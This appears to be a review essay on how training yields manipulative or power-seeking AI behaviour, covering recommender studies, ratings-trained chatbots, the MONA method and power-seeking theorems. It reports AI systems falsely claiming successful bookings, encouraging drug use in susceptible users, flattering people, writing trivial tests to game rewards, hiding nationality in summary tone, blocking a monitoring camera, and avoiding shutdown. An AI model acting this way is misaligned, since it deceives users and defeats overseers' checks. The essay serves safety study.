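With left-wing users, the trained agent began with mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which helped it identify their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half of the session on left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. Showing the strongly left-wing user one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 left-wing articles follow, the agent makes up that loss if the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by only 0.015.

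The agent uses cached values, although its behavior looks like a scheme in three stages. It counts how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on, then looks up the best action for those counts. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of user tampering without reference to foresight or intent. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. The definition suits simulations because a researcher can remove the effect of recommendations on preferences and train the recommender again, which a real platform can't do.

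A much simpler policy, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Avoiding the manipulation would therefore have sacrificed few clicks in this case, but repeated training runs still ended with the polarizing policy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. Their simulated users tend to adopt preferences that the recommender can easily satisfy, and users with certain preferences choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable. The researchers scored the items users chose separately by the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

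| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone toward the same preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, what it gave them was slightly worse than nothing. The myopic recommender, with its short horizon, also shifted preferences in that direction, but less.

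The recommender in the last row was trained on all three scores, so its better results on the second and third are expected. Its engagement was about 30 percent lower than without the penalty. Carroll and colleagues also showed that a model trained on records of users' past choices could replace the true user during training, with similar results. A company might therefore be able to check for such shifts before releasing a recommender. But random recommendations only crudely approximate how people's preferences would change on their own, and preferences that stay the same are not always better.

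### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

Language models can learn to exploit users even when each conversation is only one reply long. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training collected conversations, then made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

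In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. The model learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and some give better ratings when the model encourages them. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest.

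Training on these conversations rewards nothing that happens after the single reply, so any harm that comes to the user much later plays no part in it. The model only needs to connect cues about the user with the kind of reply such users rate highly.

Williams and colleagues also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior. Their training became unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would do.

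The safeguards they tried worked only partly. They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A company that relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

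### Evidence from real people

All the effects in the last two sections happened to simulated users, and researchers chose how those users would respond. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference change occurs in practice.

In a field experiment reported in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while the change among Democrats was too small to be statistically significant. This gives some support to the reaction that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation. But Bail's team chose the messages, so the experiment did not test whether a recommender would learn to exploit the reaction.

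In an experiment reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram users who switched to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the normal ranking evidently affected how long people stayed. Any effect on their political attitudes was too small or too slow for the experiment to detect.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI listed a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes, but it had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, a widely used model trained partly on user ratings became more flattering, as the simulations would suggest. The case provides no evidence that the model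 selectively targeted vulnerable users.

### MONA: a short horizon on purpose

If long-horizon training can find harmful strategies that nobody foresaw, developers could shorten the horizon and let people supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts expected later rewards, MONA counts an overseer's opinion of the action, so the agent maximizes

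immediate reward + overseer's approval

A person or another system gives the approval by predicting how much the action will improve the agent's prospects, and must do so without seeing what the action leads to.

In the A/B problem, an overseer who expects a further 2 after A and 9 after B would give approval to match, and an agent with a one-step horizon would choose B by 11 to 7. If A also opens a loophole worth 20 that the overseer doesn't know about, an agent under ordinary training would eventually find it and value A at 25. Under MONA, A stays at 7, because the 20 arrives after the step being rewarded.

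MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that work only in combination. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. It earns a reward for correct tests, but nobody checks whether they cover the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code, as measured by separate tests the model never saw.

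In the second, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA-trained model's were unaffected.

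The third environment is a small grid, monitored by a camera, where an agent pushes a box into a hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, but with a long horizon it learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were long enough for that without being long enough for it to learn to block the camera.

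The approval must not depend on the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA can also keep an agent from learning good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a game that included a move experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would approve it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future agents whose strategies people cannot reliably evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

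MONA also doesn't help with harm that takes a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. MONA would not have stopped the chatbot that encouraged drug use either, since one reply earned the whole reward. The results with population-based training suggest another weakness. If developers train several models with MONA and keep the one with the best final outcome, they are again selecting for that outcome.

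A later paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), first confirmed the original contrast from the published data for the grid. In 91.5 percent of cases, an ordinarily trained network blocked the camera and scored twice, while MONA never did. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples, which a real overseer might have to use. The best such agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent had probably learned very little, and the result gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

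### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A well-known argument about AI risk starts from the premise that a capable agent plans ahead. Whatever its goal, the agent would foresee that it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off, and that resources would help, so it would resist shutdown and acquire resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument.

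"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average. With n such states, the average is n / (n + 1), so more options mean more power.

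The central result is that most reward functions favor keeping options open in certain environments. Suppose that in Pac-Man, going left means death by a ghost, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible orders put the ghost first and four put a fruit first, so most versions of the goal favor staying alive. Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment with a suitable symmetry, roughly one where the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. "Most" means at least half of the versions produced by shuffling a reward function's values among the states. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), raises the minimum to three quarters in one small example with more symmetry.

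An agent's tendency to keep its options open depends on its horizon. Turner and colleagues point out that with a discount factor of zero, an agent at a fork compares only the next state on each side. If the rewards are random, each side is equally likely to look better, however many options lie further along, so an optimal but fully myopic agent has no tendency to choose the side with more options.

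Real agents aren't optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, and these groups of n don't overlap. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

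The proof does not assume that the agent plans. An agent that picks an outcome at random satisfies the condition, and a greedy agent can too. A rule that always makes the same choice does not, because changing the settings never changes its choice. The condition can also apply to a whole training process. The program that stores "start with B" does not look ahead, but a programmer could change the payments and retrain it to start with A.

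However, a retargetable agent does not always seek power in any interesting sense. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a greedy agent has five possible first moves in the game Montezuma's Revenge. It avoids the "down" move under four fifths of the rearranged rewards simply because there are four other moves. We can't infer from this that the agent will keep its options open later. For that, we would have to show that the settings can redirect the agent among later outcomes, and a greedy agent may not respond to later outcomes at all.

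### Objections and replies

Philosophers have questioned how strongly the theorems support predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that leave it more choices later. The last tendency agrees with the results of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow finds no general tendency toward the other goals on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three tendencies support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

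In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad argues that there are several problems with using the leading theorems to support the claim that artificial agents will probably disempower humanity. Pac-Man illustrates the gap between the theorems and that claim. Staying alive in the game counts as seeking power because it keeps two outcomes open, but it takes nothing from anyone.

The counting is also weak, because developers don't choose reward functions at random, so four out of six orderings doesn't mean a probability of 4/6. A company might choose one of the few reward functions for which shutdown is fine. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a reward function need not become the trained agent's goal. Training uses the reward to adjust the network, and the trained network may behave quite differently in new situations.

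In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, instead of all possible goals. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns one of these goals, they proved that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly addresses the worry about random goals, as Turner and Tadepalli's result partly addresses the one about optimality. Neither result shows that an agent that avoids shutdown in a mathematical model would take power from people in reality, which depends on what the agent can do and how people respond. The theorems are best treated as a reason to check for this behavior, not as an estimate of how likely it is.

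### What changes if the agent is bounded

Some arguments about risk hold even if an agent has no foresight. If an effect raises the score that developers select for, training can produce a system that causes it, whether or not the system represents the effect. Investigators can look for such effects without looking inside the network, by asking what the developers reward, how they choose among trained versions, and what in the world responds to the system's outputs.

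However, selection can only favor effects that occur during training. If users later stopped reacting to opposing articles, the polarizing recommender would keep showing those articles until it was trained further. Developers who test under training conditions therefore have a fair chance of catching learned manipulation, but they also need to include enough vulnerable users. A test on 100 typical users would include only about two like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and the average result would look fine.

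Other arguments depend on the system anticipating something new. For example, an agent might behave well until it has the means to resist correction, or find its way around a safeguard that did not exist during training. A habit could occasionally lead to the same result by luck, but doing this reliably in unfamiliar situations requires some representation of later events that affects the present choice. Leela and the Sokoban network show that training can produce such a representation in a game. Researchers could start with a revaluation test to find out whether a particular language model has one for matters like its own shutdown.

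The power-seeking theorems can apply to a system that doesn't look ahead, but only if its training responds to later outcomes and could have steered it toward either side of the choice. That is plausible for an agent trained on the results of long tasks and much less so for a ranker trained on single clicks. Even for the agent, we would still need evidence of what it learned and whether keeping its options open would conflict with what people want.
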